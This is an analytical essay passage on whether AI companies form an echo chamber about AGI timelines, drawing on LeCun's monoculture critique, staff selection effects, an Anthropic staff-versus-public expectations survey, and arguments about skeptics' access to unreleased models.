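LeCun argued at VivaTech that the laboratories poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so nobody can risk deviating. He called the result a monoculture. Some members of online communities that expect AGI soon make a similar complaint. One forum writer described a group of people giving each other shorter and shorter timelines, from ten years down to two. According to this writer, the group's seemingly vigorous disagreements are often about whether AGI is three or seven years away, and people who briefly consider LeCun's arguments usually make fun of him and move on.

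Someone replied that LeCun is unusual even among leading scientists, and named Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Sutskever as more optimistic about language models. This is a fair reason not to treat LeCun as representative of the field. But counting famous names is unreliable, since by November 2025 Sutskever was saying that present methods would peter out.

There is good evidence that people with certain beliefs are more likely to join an AI lab. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Someone who thought in 2021 that powerful AI was 50 years away had little reason to join. Agreement among these employees therefore partly reflects who applied, so their opinions should not be counted as independent. But selection doesn't make a belief false, and the people who expected AI to become important soon were right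 about that, whatever happens with AGI.

Employees disagree publicly about safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September 2026, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day the company went public. But the protesters wanted to ban AI that builds more powerful AI, and a ban only seems urgent to someone who thinks such AI may come soon. This fits the complaint that the fiercest arguments are among people with similar AGI timelines.

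Other evidence fits the idea of a monoculture less well. Ege Erdil works at Google DeepMind and has a median date of 2040 for full automation, so the company evidently doesn't require employees to have short timelines. Semafor calls LeCun's view that scaling language models will not lead to AGI "more or less consensus" and says hardly anyone thinks bigger clusters of chips are enough. That may overstate the agreement, given how LeCun describes his former colleagues. Doubting that bigger clusters are enough is also a narrower position than LeCun's, because someone can hold it and still expect AGI from language models with better training. The survey in which three-quarters of AI researchers doubted scaling can't settle what people in companies think, since only about a fifth of its 475 respondents worked in corporate research.

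The risks for less famous skeptics are harder to judge. LeCun has a Turing Award and a university post, and Mowshowitz remarked that Karpathy has enough money to do what he wants. A junior engineer who thinks the company's approach is wrong may have trouble getting computing power to try another, and may decide to say nothing. Newspapers seldom report such cases, so the famous dissenters probably make dissent look safer than it is.

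### What staff and the public expect

Survey data give a better picture of the gap between insiders and everyone else. In August 2026 Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, gives further figures.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
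|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

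The last row comes from feeding people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, so it depends on that model as well as on their beliefs. The economy would double in about four and a half years at 17.1% annual growth, and in about 13 years at 5.4%. Karpathy expected growth to stay near 2% even after AGI, which made him more skeptical on this question than the American public.

The two samples differ in quality. The public survey had 10,980 respondents from an opt-in online panel, weighted to resemble the adult population. The staff survey was an unweighted internal poll of 1,334 people. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so most probably did not answer. Members of the public could also choose "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. If a fifth of respondents chose "don't know" on the question about Nobel-level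 discoveries, 39% of the rest would be 31% of all respondents.

These problems are much too small to explain a gap of 52 percentage points. When the polling company asked 7,613 people again in late September, the public figure had risen from 39% to 44%. OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof about a week before the second survey began, which may partly explain the rise.

Sacher and colleagues think the gap comes from different experience with AI. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the groups seem to share a view of how the economy works but expect different things from the technology. Staff also report saving more time, which fits this explanation because they use the best models all day. But such reports are unreliable, as METR found when it looked at how much faster Anthropic's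 researchers thought they had become.

An echo chamber could produce the same gap. Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about 2030, and colleagues' opinions could have the most influence on forecasts. The survey would be more informative if it had included AI researchers who use the same models but work elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds wide gaps between AI experts and the public over jobs, the economy and healthcare, so at least some of the difference probably comes from knowing the subject rather than from working at one company.

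The forecasting record is another reason to doubt that the insiders are simply fooling one another. In Benjamin Todd's comparison, company leaders predicted recent progress better than the general public did, whereas people in a bad echo chamber should do worse than outsiders. However, none of those forecasts was about AGI itself.

### Do skeptics just lack access?

Insiders sometimes tell critics that they have not seen the best systems. Karpathy estimated in October 2026 that only about 5,000 people had seen them. This is a serious point because OpenAI's mathematical results came from unreleased models, and someone who knew only the public ones had good reason to think such results were further off.

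But companies usually release their models, or something close to them, before long, so lack of access explains why dissenters might be months behind much better than it explains why their forecasts differ by decades. Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents in December 2025 while he was independent, using products anyone could buy. Sutskever had as much access as anyone at OpenAI until 2024 and came away with doubts. LeCun could use Meta's internal models until late 2025, though these were not the strongest in the industry.

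Outsiders also cannot check the argument, which makes it convenient for companies that want to be trusted. Companies can strengthen it by giving independent researchers access, as Anthropic did with METR, but Anthropic still redacted much of the best evidence. Sutton and Karpathy think today's systems cannot learn an unfamiliar job over several months. If an unreleased model had done so, its developer would have a strong commercial reason to demonstrate it.
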